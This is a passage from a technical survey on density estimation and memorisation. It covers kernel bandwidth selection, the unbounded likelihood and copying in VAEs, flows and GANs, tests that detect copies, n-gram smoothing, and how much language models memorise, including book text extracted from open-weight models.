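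Bölat and colleagues tested the method on two electricity datasets. One held daily consumption in 15 European countries for 2,099 days, and the other hourly load and generation in Denmark, with eight numbers for each of 8,784 hours. They compared samples from each model with data held out from training. A version that also fitted a weight for each bump beat the equally weighted one throughout. Mixtures of normal curves with about as many parameters did better on the European data and about equally well on the Danish data, but they sometimes collapsed onto a data point during training. The leave-one-out model can't collapse this way, but it needs one bump per observation, so it becomes unwieldy with large datasets.

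### Practice in 2025 and 2026

All these rules remain in use. The R Project's *Bandwidth Selectors for Kernel Density Estimation* lists two normal-reference rules, unbiased and biased cross-validation, and the Sheather-Jones rule. The R package kdensity uses a normal-reference rule by default for symmetric kernels and least-squares cross-validation for asymmetric ones. The pattern-recognition routine *parzenml* in PRTools still maximises the leave-one-out likelihood. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) describes that criterion as standard.

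The recommendation for general use with one-dimensional data has changed little since 1996. *Kernel Density Estimation and Convolution Revisited* (2025) says that the Sheather-Jones approach has "gained general recommendation". For extreme tails, *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimation* (2013) advises transforming the data first. In several dimensions, where the bandwidth may be a matrix, *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025) warns that plug-in rules require a lot of computation, because each stage involves a numerical optimisation.

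Newer work mostly adapts the rules to cases where the standard assumptions fail. *Weak-Curvature AMISE and Plug-in Bandwidth Selection for Kernel Density Estimation* (2026) extends plug-in selection to densities with kinks. In its simulations, the new rule's error fell at close to the usual n^(−4/5) rate, and a normal-reference rule had a larger error. The paper presents this as a check on the theory because it did not optimise the auxiliary bandwidth.

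*Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) found that the leave-one-out likelihood is unsuitable for checking a classifier's calibration, which means checking, for example, whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Kernel smoothing can estimate how often they happen by averaging the outcomes of similar predictions. But the leave-one-out likelihood led to a tiny bandwidth, so the estimate for each prediction was little more than the outcome of its nearest neighbour. The criterion measures how well a kernel estimate describes the density of the predictions, not how well it estimates how often they come true.

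The rule for choosing a bandwidth can also be learned. In *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score*, Liang and Du (2026) trained a small neural network to turn five numbers (the sample size, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis) into a bandwidth. The training samples came from many known densities, so the network could learn which bandwidth gave new observations the highest average log-density. It beat Silverman's normal-reference rule, the Sheather-Jones rule and least-squares cross-validation on ten families of densities, with the largest gains in small samples. A version trained only on random mixtures of normal curves did almost as well.

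Liang and Du trace the poor results of the older rules in very small samples to chance clusters. When a few observations happen to lie close together, a rule can produce an extremely small h, and the estimate then gives almost no density to plausible values. The learned rule is less prone to this because its input does not include the individual gaps between observations. The comparison favours the learned rule, since the older rules are designed to minimise squared error and the test used the log-density. Leave-one-out likelihood, which has the same objective as the learned rule, was not tested.

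Rare observations far out in the tails also dominated the network's training score and raised the learned bandwidth, so Liang and Du restricted both the true density and the estimate to a bounded interval. Broniatowski and colleagues had recommended truncating or transforming the data for the same reason in 1989.

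## Neural density models with the same unbounded likelihood, and tests for copying, from 2013

Kernel estimates need impractically large samples in high dimensions, so researchers modelling images turned to neural networks. Papamakarios classes neural density models as parametric because they have a fixed number of weights and don't have to store the sample. Their likelihood can still be unbounded, as it was for the mixture of two normal curves, because a network flexible enough to describe photographs can also put a very narrow bump of density on a single training image.

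Three kinds of neural generative model came into wide use after 2013: variational autoencoders, normalising flows and generative adversarial networks. If the networks are unrestricted, all three can best meet their training objectives by concentrating probability on the training examples.

### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave a practical way to train models that turn random codes into data. The model first draws a code z, a short list of random numbers. A network, the decoder, converts z into the mean μ(z) and variance σ²(z) of a normal distribution, and the model draws the data point from that. The density of a data point averages over all possible codes:

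p(x) = ∫ N(x; μ(z), σ²(z)) p(z) dz.

This is a mixture of infinitely many normal curves. The integral is usually too hard to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. A second network, the encoder, estimates which codes could have produced x. The bound falls short of the log-likelihood by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the encoder's estimate to the correct distribution of codes.

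Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that the likelihood has no upper limit if the decoder can choose any variance. A decoder with one hidden unit is enough. Its mean is always the same training point xᵢ, and for a one-dimensional code its variance is

σ²(z) = exp(α tanh(αz) − α).

When α is large, negative codes give a variance close to e^(−2α) and positive codes give a variance close to 1. As α grows, half the probability therefore concentrates in a spike at xᵢ, while the other half keeps the density at the other observations above zero. If the spike is at the four-minute wait, the log-likelihood of the five waiting times is about 19 at α = 50 and 69 at α = 100, compared with −12.3 for the best single normal curve.

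The resulting model is useless because half its draws are practically copies of one observation, and the rest come from a bell curve around that observation. Mattei and Frellsen connect this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They also trained two variational autoencoders on face images, one with an unconstrained variance and one with a variance of at least 1/16. The training bound of the unconstrained model appeared to grow without limit while the model got worse at predicting new faces.

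The usual remedy is to add a constant to the variance or hold it fixed. If the variance is at least v in every direction, the log-likelihood can't exceed −(nd/2) log(2πv). Mattei and Frellsen showed that the best possible fit is then a mixture of at most n normal distributions, and that a sufficiently flexible decoder can get arbitrarily close to it.

With a fixed standard deviation σ, this is the same mixture as in the convolution sieve. For the waiting times, it has three components at σ = 1 minute, but at σ = 0.01 minutes it has five narrow bumps, one on each observation. So a minimum variance guarantees that a best fit exists, but that fit still copies the data if the minimum is small.

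For black-and-white images, the decoder gives each pixel a probability of being white. The likelihood therefore can't exceed 1, but maximising it still favours copying the training images. If all the pixel probabilities for a code are 0 or 1, that code always produces the same image. A decoder can use such codes to approach an equal mixture of the n training images. This mixture is the empirical distribution, which has the highest likelihood of any discrete distribution.

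### Normalising flows and dequantisation

A normalising flow uses an invertible network g to transform random noise into data. Because g is invertible, the density at x is the density of the noise at g⁻¹(x) divided by the factor by which g stretches volume there. A flow can therefore raise the likelihood by compressing a region of noise into a tiny region around a training point. For the waiting times, g could squeeze each fifth of the noise distribution into a width h around one observation and rise steeply between observations. This gives nearly the same density as the boxes, so the log-likelihood again grows without limit as h shrinks.

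Digital images cause a further problem because their pixel values are whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, point out that a density model can then reach an arbitrarily high likelihood even on test data. Suppose a clinic rounds its waits to the nearest minute. A model with a box of width h on each whole number from 0 to 10 gives every recorded wait a density of 1/(11h), including waits outside the training data. At h = 0.001, each new wait adds about 4.5 to the log-likelihood, and this grows without limit as h shrinks. Held-out data would reveal spikes on a continuous sample, but it can't reveal them here because the new waits fall on the same whole numbers.

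Dequantisation solves this by adding uniform noise u between 0 and 1 to every value. Let P be the distribution of the recorded data and q the model's density. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model gives to the cell of side 1 that starts at x, so Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du. Then

Σ P(x) ∫ log q(x + u) du ≤ Σ P(x) log Q(x) ≤ 0.

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because Q(x) is a probability. The left-hand side is the average log-density that training maximises, so that average can no longer exceed zero. Concentrating probability in part of a cell lowers the average. For each observation in a cell, putting 90% of the cell's probability in one half lowers it by 0.51, compared with spreading the probability evenly.

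*Flow++* (2019) confirms that uniform noise stops a flow from collapsing to point masses, but notes that smooth networks have difficulty fitting the sharp-edged cubes of constant density it produces. It replaces the uniform noise with learned noise and subtracts the log-density of that noise from the training score. Concentrating the noise then doesn't raise the score, because the subtracted term grows too. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) found that more flexible noise distributions consistently improved results on image data.

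However, dequantisation only rules out spikes narrower than one pixel value. For n different training images, the best dequantised fit spreads probability 1/n evenly over the unit cube at each image. With 50,000 images, its average log-density on the training data is −log 50,000, or about −10.8, and rounding down any sample gives an exact training image. But this model gives new images a density of zero, so its held-out log-likelihood is minus infinity.

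### Generative adversarial networks

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generative model without using likelihood. A generator turns random noise into examples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example came from the data rather than the generator. Training improves the discriminator's estimates and adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err as often as possible.

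If the data have distribution p and the generator has distribution q, the best discriminator is

D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

This is the same share of combined probability that Kiefer and Wolfowitz used to compare two distributions. Against this discriminator, the generator's best strategy is to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and log 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. With unrestricted networks, the generator therefore recovers p exactly.

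*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) explains that the training set has to be used in place of the true distribution, because nobody can draw unlimited examples from the latter. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that the best generator is then no longer guaranteed to match the true distribution. If nothing restricts the generator, the optimum is the empirical distribution.

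For the five waiting times, every generator with a continuous distribution has a divergence of 0.69 from the sample, whether it is the fitted normal or a set of very narrow boxes. A generator that copies an observation half the time and otherwise draws from a continuous distribution has a divergence of 0.22, and one that always copies has a divergence of zero. Because the divergence is the same for all continuous generators, it doesn't show how to improve one. The 2017 paper suggests this is the main reason the generator's training signal often vanishes. It adds that limited networks and alternating training may reduce these problems in practice, but that the right balance is hard to find.

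*Generalization and Memorization* (2020) calls the expected drift toward the empirical distribution the "memorization phenomenon". It notes that these models do surprisingly well in practice, and looks for the explanation in the training process.

### Evidence on copying before and after 2019

In 2019 the evidence suggested that adversarial networks didn't copy. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, searched for the code z that brings a generator's output G(z) as close as possible to a given image. If a generator has memorised its training images, it should reproduce them more accurately than images it has never seen. They measured the relative gap

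(median error on new images − median error on training images) / median error on new images,

and tested whether the two sets of errors could come from the same distribution.

Two adversarial networks trained on 26,000 celebrity faces each had almost the same errors on training images as on new ones. Webster and colleagues concluded that overfitting was "not detectable" in purely adversarial models. Overfitting was obvious in models trained to reconstruct particular images from codes when they were trained on 128 or 1,024 images, but it had almost disappeared at 8,192. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports a related argument by Nagarajan and colleagues that it is harder for a generator to memorise the training data than to produce realistic new data.

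This evidence had two weaknesses. Webster and colleagues couldn't train purely adversarial models on the small datasets where the other models memorised most, so they compared the two kinds of model at different sample sizes. The test also measured a difference across the whole training set. If a generator had memorised 100 of 26,000 faces, the median would hardly change, and the two distributions of errors would differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points at any threshold.

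The view changed as researchers looked at individual images. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, found that the illustrations in several published papers included generated pictures very similar to training images. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, ranked the outputs of several models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found near-copies from every model. Near-copies of one car that appears several times in the training set were especially common. They considered this roughly consistent with what Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had found for diffusion models.

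By 2024, it was clear that generative models can reproduce training data. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes memorisation caused by overfitting from memorisation caused by the data distribution. It compares the number of dimensions in which the true data can vary near a point with the number in which the model's outputs vary. A spike on a training image has zero dimensions, because every draw from it is the same.

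### How copies pass the usual checks

Papers on generative models often show each generated image beside its nearest neighbour in the training set. Theis and colleagues tested this check on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by comparing 28 × 28 crops with slightly shifted crops of the same images. A shift of two pixels, which people hardly notice, could be enough to change the nearest neighbour, so a model that stores shifted training images would pass the check.

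Held-out likelihood can be used to detect a model that only copies, but not one that copies most of the time. Suppose a model draws from a good density p with probability 0.01, and otherwise returns a training image with invisible noise added. Its density at any new image x is at least 0.01p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, about 4.61, lower than that of p. That would be a huge loss for the waiting times, where the fitted normal's log-likelihood averages −2.46 per observation. But Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands on images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so a model whose outputs are 99% copies can have nearly the best held-out likelihood.

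The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is the most common measure of image quality. It uses a trained network to convert real and generated images into lists of features, then compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. A model that only returns its training set gets a perfect score of zero if the real images are also the training set. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that such a model beat the best published models even when the real images came from a separate test set.

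### The leave-one-out memorisation score

To find memorised points one at a time, van den Burg and Williams compare how likely a training point is with and without that point in the training data:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | all n points) − log P(xᵢ | all points except xᵢ).

P is the density that the training method gives to xᵢ, averaged over the random starting weights and other randomness in training. A score of 10 means that including xᵢ in the training data makes its density e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times higher.

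For a kernel estimate, these scores add up to the difference between the ordinary and leave-one-out log-likelihoods. The scores below are for normal bumps on the five waiting times.

| Bandwidth h | Score of the observation at 1 | Score of the observation at 8 | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 800 | 1,148 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 7.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 1.2 |

The same fitted density can memorise in one place and generalise in another. At h = 1, including the isolated wait of 8 minutes in the fit raises the density there by a factor of about 2,400, while including the wait of 1 minute raises it by a factor of less than 1.5, because nearby waits already contribute density there.

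Van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts and trained a model with each part left out in turn, because retraining a neural network once for every training point would take far too long. They repeated this ten times with new splits, so every point was in the training data for 90 models and absent for 10. The score compares the average density that the two groups of models assign to the point.

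For a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. They look large partly because each image consists of 3,072 pixel values. A score of 97 averages about 0.03 per value, which is the gain from making a 3,072-dimensional bump 3% narrower in every direction.

Many of the highly memorised images were not obvious outliers. On a set of 162,770 celebrity faces, more than half of the images in the top 5% of memorisation scores had a log-density within the central 90% of values when they were in the training data. One image of a handwritten digit had a log-density of −178 when it was left out of the training data and −97 when it was included, which was about average for images of that digit. Looking for images with a low density under the finished model would therefore miss many memorised ones.

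Memorisation also started early on the handwritten digits. The highest scores were already large before a gap appeared between training and test loss, so stopping training when the gap appeared would not have prevented memorisation. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 removed the gap and lowered the largest score from about 210 to 80, but didn't eliminate memorisation.

On the faces, the score did not correlate strongly with a nearest-neighbour test, which divides each training image's distance to the closest held-out image by its distance to the closest generated one. The score measures how much the density at an image depends on having that image in the training data, whereas the ratio depends on which images happen to be in the generated and held-out samples.

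Computing the score requires a model with a density, which rules out adversarial networks, and it means training many models. The score can also miss memorisation of duplicated images. If an image appears five times in the training data, leaving out one copy changes the density little, even if the model reproduces the image constantly. Van den Burg and Williams set duplicates aside to focus on memorisation of isolated points. They also left open what counts as a high score, because values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

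### Estimating how often a model copies

Casey Meehan, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Sanjoy Dasgupta proposed a test in 2020 that needs only samples. It compares n generated points and n held-out points by their distances to the nearest training point. Let Δ be the number of pairs, out of n², in which the held-out point is closer. If the model matches the true distribution, Δ should be about n²/2, and the test statistic is

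Z = (Δ − n²/2) / √(n²(2n + 1)/12).

A strongly negative Z means that the generated points are suspiciously close to the training data. But a model can copy some points and generate poor, distant ones otherwise, and the two effects can cancel.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by examining the region around each training point separately. They count an output as a copy if it lies in a ball around a training point to which the model assigns at least λ times the true probability, provided that the true probability is at most γ. The copy rate is the share of the model's outputs that are copies.

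Even kernel estimates can have a high copy rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for any bandwidth sequence, sample size n and suitable kernel, there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/3, at least a tenth of the estimate's draws are copies. The proof in their appendix gives a stronger result, that at least half the draws are copies for every sample.

The argument uses a true distribution that is spread very thinly. Suppose n = 100, the bumps are normal with h = 1 minute, λ = 20 and γ = 1/4,000. Half of each bump lies within 0.67 minutes of its centre, so the estimate gives that interval a probability of at least 0.5/100 = 0.005. If waiting times are uniform over 5,400 minutes, the true probability of the interval is 0.00025, a twentieth of that. Every draw from the estimate that lands in one of these intervals is therefore a copy, and at least half of all draws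 land in one.

This doesn't contradict the consistency of kernel estimates, because the distribution in the proof depends on n and h. For a fixed density and a bandwidth that shrinks slowly enough, the copying eventually disappears. The theorem also assumes that the bandwidth depends only on n. A bandwidth computed from the data would reflect how far apart the waits were, and the normal-reference rule would give about 660 minutes here.

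To measure the copy rate of a real model, the method has to estimate the true probability of very small balls, most of which contain no training point except the one at the centre. It estimates the probability of a larger ball and scales it down. If the data vary in k dimensions locally, a ball with a tenth of the radius should have about 10^(−k) times the probability. For each training point, the method then finds the largest ball centred there that meets the definition, and counts how many newly generated examples fall inside these balls.

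Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried their method on 2,000 points forming two crescents in the plane. Their artificial model returned one of 20 training points, with a little noise, in 10% to 40% of draws, and sampled from a blurred version of the true distribution the rest of the time. With λ = 20 and γ = 1/4,000, their method detected the copying at every rate. The 2020 test missed it at 10% and 20%, and detected it at 30% only when applied separately to each of 20 clusters of the data.

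The scaling step assumes that the true distribution is smooth at small scales. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that some such assumption is necessary, because without it no method can guarantee an accurate copy rate from any fixed number of training points. The measured copy rate can also vary greatly with the user's choice of λ and γ. The test still misses copies altered by a colour filter.

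### Widths that collapse on copies

Feature likelihood divergence (FLD) uses the tendency of a bump with its own width to collapse onto an observation. Jiralerspong and colleagues place a bump on each generated image and fit the widths to the training images, so a very narrow bump reveals a copy of a training image.

They first use a trained image network, DINOv2, to convert every image into a list of d features, since distances between features reflect visual similarity better than distances between pixels. They then put a normal bump of width σⱼ on each of the m generated images gⱼ:

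p(x) = (1/m) Σ N(x; gⱼ, σⱼ²).

The widths maximise the likelihood of the training images, with a small base likelihood added for each image. If a generated image is a tiny distance r from one training image and far from the rest, the best width is about r/√d. For example, a generated wait of 4.001 minutes next to an observed wait of 4 gets a width of about 0.001. A held-out wait of 4.3 is about 300 widths away, so it gets almost no density from that bump.

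The final score is

FLD = −(100/d) × (log-likelihood of held-out test images) − C,

where the constant C makes the score zero for a perfect generator. Lower scores are better. To check for overfitting, one calculates the score on the training images as well and subtracts the test score. A negative gap means that the generated images resemble the training set more than the test set.

The results below include the 2020 three-sample statistic, for which a negative value would indicate copying. PFGM++ is closely related to diffusion models, DiT-XL-2 is a diffusion model, and the other three are adversarial networks.

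| Model and dataset | FLD | Training score minus test score | Three-sample statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGAN-Mod, CIFAR-10 | 24.22 | 0.10 | 26.1 |
| BigGAN-Deep, CIFAR-10 | 9.28 | −0.05 | 55.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL, CIFAR-10 | 5.58 | −0.23 | 36.8 |
| PFGM++, CIFAR-10 | 4.58 | −0.35 | 32.8 |
| DiT-XL-2, ImageNet | 1.98 | −0.99 | 22.6 |

Jiralerspong and colleagues reported results for 23 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was negative in 20 of them, while the three-sample statistic was positive in all 23. Some of the best models had the largest gaps. Jiralerspong and colleagues call the overfitting on CIFAR-10 benign because these models also scored well on the test images.

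They also replaced generated images with training images altered by, for example, blurring, cropping or rotation. FLD was the only measure they tried that detected the copies under every alteration, although the copies affected it less when the changes were large. The three-sample test missed copies with the largest changes and detected the others only when copies made up a substantial share of the sample.

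A model that copies can still get a good FLD score, because FLD combines image quality, variety and novelty in one number. In these experiments, quality had the largest effect on the score and novelty generally the smallest. To find individual copies, one can rank the generated images by the highest density that each one's bump gives to any training image. For PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, near-copies appeared even 1% of the way down this ranking. The user has to choose the cutoff for copying, and the ranking depends on which network supplies the features.

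### Tests in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still test for copying in both ways. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* measures closeness to training points, while Lemley and Cooper's definition for text depends on how much training has raised the text's probability. Maillard and Goldt describe an experiment with two face models that suggests another check. If models trained on separate sets of images produce nearly the same image from the same noise, that image can't be a copy of a picture that appears in only one of the sets.

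Lemley and Cooper's definition is close to the leave-one-out score. A language model's probabilities are easy to calculate, but it is hard to know what probability a passage would have had if the model had not been trained on it, because retraining a large model once for every passage is too expensive.

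## Language models, from smoothed word counts to memorised text

A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of words. Because words are discrete, maximum likelihood sets each sequence's probability to its observed frequency. Any sequence missing from the data therefore gets probability zero, and most possible sequences are missing from any collection of text.

### Counting word pairs

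Suppose a clinic's records contain four notes:

- she waited an hour
- he waited ten minutes
- she waited until noon
- he left after ten minutes

A simple model predicts each word from the one before it. Let c(v, w) be the number of times that w follows v, and let c(v) be the sum of these counts over all w. The maximum likelihood estimate is

P(w | v) = c(v, w)/c(v).

The words after "waited" are "an", "ten" and "until", once each, so each has probability 1/3. Half the notes begin with "he", and half of the words after "he" are "waited". The note "he waited until noon" therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, even though nobody wrote it. Altogether, a third of the notes this model generates are new.

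But "she left after an hour" has probability zero, because "she left" and "after an" never occur in the notes. The notes contain 11 different words, which can form 121 pairs, and only 11 of those pairs appear. Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* points out that if a pair such as "burnish the" is missing from the training text, a speech recogniser can't output it, however clear the recording.

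### Moving probability to unseen pairs

The simplest remedy is to pretend that every pair occurred once more than it did. With V words in the vocabulary,

P(w | v) = (c(v, w) + 1)/(c(v) + V).

After "she", the probability of "waited" falls from 1 to 3/13, and each of the other ten words gets 1/13. This moves 77% of the probability to pairs that never occurred and makes "she noon" as likely as "she left". Chen and Goodman found that adding a constant to the counts performed poorly on news articles and other English text.

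I. J. Good, who later proposed the roughness penalty with Gaskins, published a better estimate of the unseen share in 1953. Let N_r be the number of different pairs that occur exactly r times, and n the total number of pairs in the text. The Good-Turing estimate treats a pair seen r times as if it had occurred

r* = (r + 1) N_(r+1)/N_r

times, and leaves a total probability of N₁/n for everything unseen.

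Leaving one observation out shows why this is reasonable. If we remove one occurrence of a pair from the text, the pair is missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once, and such occurrences make up N₁/n of the total. The removed pair occurs r times in the rest if it occurred r + 1 times in the full text. There are (r + 1)N_(r+1) such occurrences, and dividing them equally among the N_r pairs with count r gives r*.

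The four notes contain 13 pairs. Nine different pairs occur once and two occur twice, so the unseen pairs get 9/13, or 69%, of the probability, and a pair seen once counts as 2 × 2/9 = 0.44 occurrences. The formula gives zero for pairs seen twice, because no pair occurs three times. Large collections have similar gaps among their frequent pairs, so in practice people smooth the N_r as well, or correct only the small counts. The formula also doesn't determine how to divide the unseen share among the unseen pairs.

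Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney addressed that in 1995. Their method subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from each observed count and gives the freed probability mainly to words that appear in many contexts. In the version that Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, uses,

P(w | v) = max(c(v, w) − D, 0)/c(v) + λ(v) A(w)/Σ A(w′).

Here A(w) is the number of different words that come directly before w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The factor λ(v) is D times the number of different words that follow v, divided by c(v), which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

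Goodman's example is "Francisco", which may be common in a newspaper but nearly always follows "San", so it is unlikely after "on", unlike "Tuesday", which follows many different words. In the clinic's notes, "ten" and "minutes" each occur twice, but "ten" follows two different words and "minutes" follows only "ten". With D = 0.5, the probabilities after "she" are as follows.

| Next word | Times seen after "she" | Maximum likelihood | Add-one | Kneser-Ney |
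|---|---|---|---|---|
| waited | 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| ten | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.045 |
| minutes | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| All unseen words together | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

"She left after an hour" now has a probability of about 0.00015 instead of zero. The method still makes "she ten" more likely than "she left", because it uses only counts and four notes contain very little text. It did well on realistic amounts of text. Goodman reports that in a larger comparison he ran with Chen, a variant of Kneser-Ney smoothing consistently beat every other method.

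### What corresponds to the bandwidth

Count smoothing spreads the probability of each observation over other values, as a kernel does. For categories, John Aitchison and Colin Aitken proposed a kernel that leaves a share 1 − h of each observation where it is and divides the remaining h equally among the other categories. *Bayesian Bandwidths in Semiparametric Modelling for Nonnegative Orthant Data with Diagnostics* (2021) gives the formula. If we average this kernel over n observations and compare the result with add-one smoothing, the two are identical when

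h = (V − 1)/(n + V).

After "she", n is 2 and V is 11, so the bandwidth h is 0.77. It goes to zero as n grows, but slowly if the vocabulary is large. For a word seen 1,000 times in a vocabulary of 50,000, h is still 0.98, so almost all the probability moves away from the observed pairs. This helps explain why add-one smoothing does badly.

Unlike a density estimate, an estimate over a fixed vocabulary is consistent in L1 distance even with h = 0, so the bandwidth is there to remove zeros and reduce the error in finite samples. Another difference is that words have no natural distance between them, so this kernel treats "left" and "noon" as equally close to "waited". Kneser-Ney smoothing divides the probability unequally but still ignores meaning.

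The amount of smoothing can't be chosen from the training text alone, just as h can't be chosen by the ordinary likelihood. A common method mixes the pair frequencies, with weight λ, and the single-word frequencies, with weight 1 − λ. Chen and Goodman note that if the same text supplies both the frequencies and λ, the best value is λ = 1, which means no smoothing. People therefore fit λ on held-out text, or rotate which part of the text they hold out.

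### The exact optimum over whole documents

A model can also predict each word from several previous words. Goodman tested sequences of up to 20 words and found little improvement beyond five to seven. Long sequences rarely repeat, so their counts are little help in predicting new text.

In the extreme case, the model predicts each word from all the words before it in the document. In the clinic's notes, "he waited" occurs once and is followed by "ten", so maximum likelihood now gives "he waited until noon" a probability of zero. Each of the four notes gets a probability of exactly 1/4, so the model can no longer generate anything new. The log-likelihood rises from −7.5 for the pair model to −5.5.

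Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of the document, so training a model to predict the next word is maximum likelihood over whole documents. By the equal-weights argument, the optimum for any corpus of n different documents gives each a probability of 1/n, which is the empirical distribution. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, Elgorni and Lucibello (2026) mention this pull toward the empirical distribution as one explanation of why most families of generative models tend to memorise.

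Neural language models use long contexts, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), yet most of what they generate is new. One reason is that the same parameters produce every prediction, so a change that makes one document more likely also affects the others. The pair model, for example, produces new notes because it makes the same prediction after "she waited" as after "he waited". Neural networks share parameters more flexibly, so similar contexts can lead to similar predictions. They also have limited room to store text, and training usually passes over each document only a few times.

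### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small models can memorise by training them on random text, which has no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token took 11 bits to write down and the whole sequence took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, a code based on the model's probabilities needs only about −log₂ p bits, and the reduction from 704 bits measures how much of the sequence the model has stored.

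The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They stored small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

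For real text, Morris and colleagues counted only the saving beyond that of a reference model trained on much more data, so that general knowledge of English would not count as memorisation. The amount memorised rose with dataset size until the data exceeded the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to predict new text better. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With large datasets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen text, so ordinary prediction explained the remaining successes. Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates from their data, whereas training sets for large models always retain some.

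A model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same trend. A simple test guessed from the model's loss whether a sequence was in the training data. On a scale where 50% is no better than chance, the test scored 96% when the model had been trained on 19 million sequences and 55% when it had been trained on 171 million.

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 using random labels. The estimate seems to depend on the material and the training setup. All such measurements are lower bounds, because training may not reach the best possible fit.

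Even at the highest of these figures, a model's capacity is tiny compared with a modern training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives it about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Such a model can't come close to the empirical distribution of its corpus, but it can still store some documents whole. A book of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, would use only about one part in 100,000 of the capacity.

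### Repeated documents

Whether a model memorises a document depends heavily on how often the document appears in the training data. The distribution that exactly minimises training loss gives a document that appears 100 times 100 times the probability of one that appears once. During training, each extra copy acts as another pass over the text.

*Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, summarises earlier measurements of how duplication affects memorisation. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. That year, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages reduced word-for-word copying about tenfold. Near-duplicates also increase memorisation, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

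Language models can also reproduce text that is rare in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 outputs that an open model called Comma generated without a prompt, each containing a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. It counted how often the first 50 tokens of each output's longest copied passage occurred in the training data. The median was 25 times, and 40% of these 50-token sequences occurred at least 100 times. But 18% occurred only once, so removing exact duplicates would not prevent all copying.

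Training on each document only once also limits memorisation, but this is becoming harder. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of the largest models have exhausted the high-quality public text and now must train on the same data several times. Near-duplicates and reworded templates also remain even after aggressive filtering.

### How much of known books models reproduce

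Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public parameters for memorisation of 200 books. For passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

This threshold is demanding, because even if every token had a probability of 90%, the probability of getting 50 in a row would be 0.5%. As a check, they tested a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

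Average memorisation rates were low. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But rates varied enormously between books. The table shows the share of each book that lies in passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | Probability of at least 50% |
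|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
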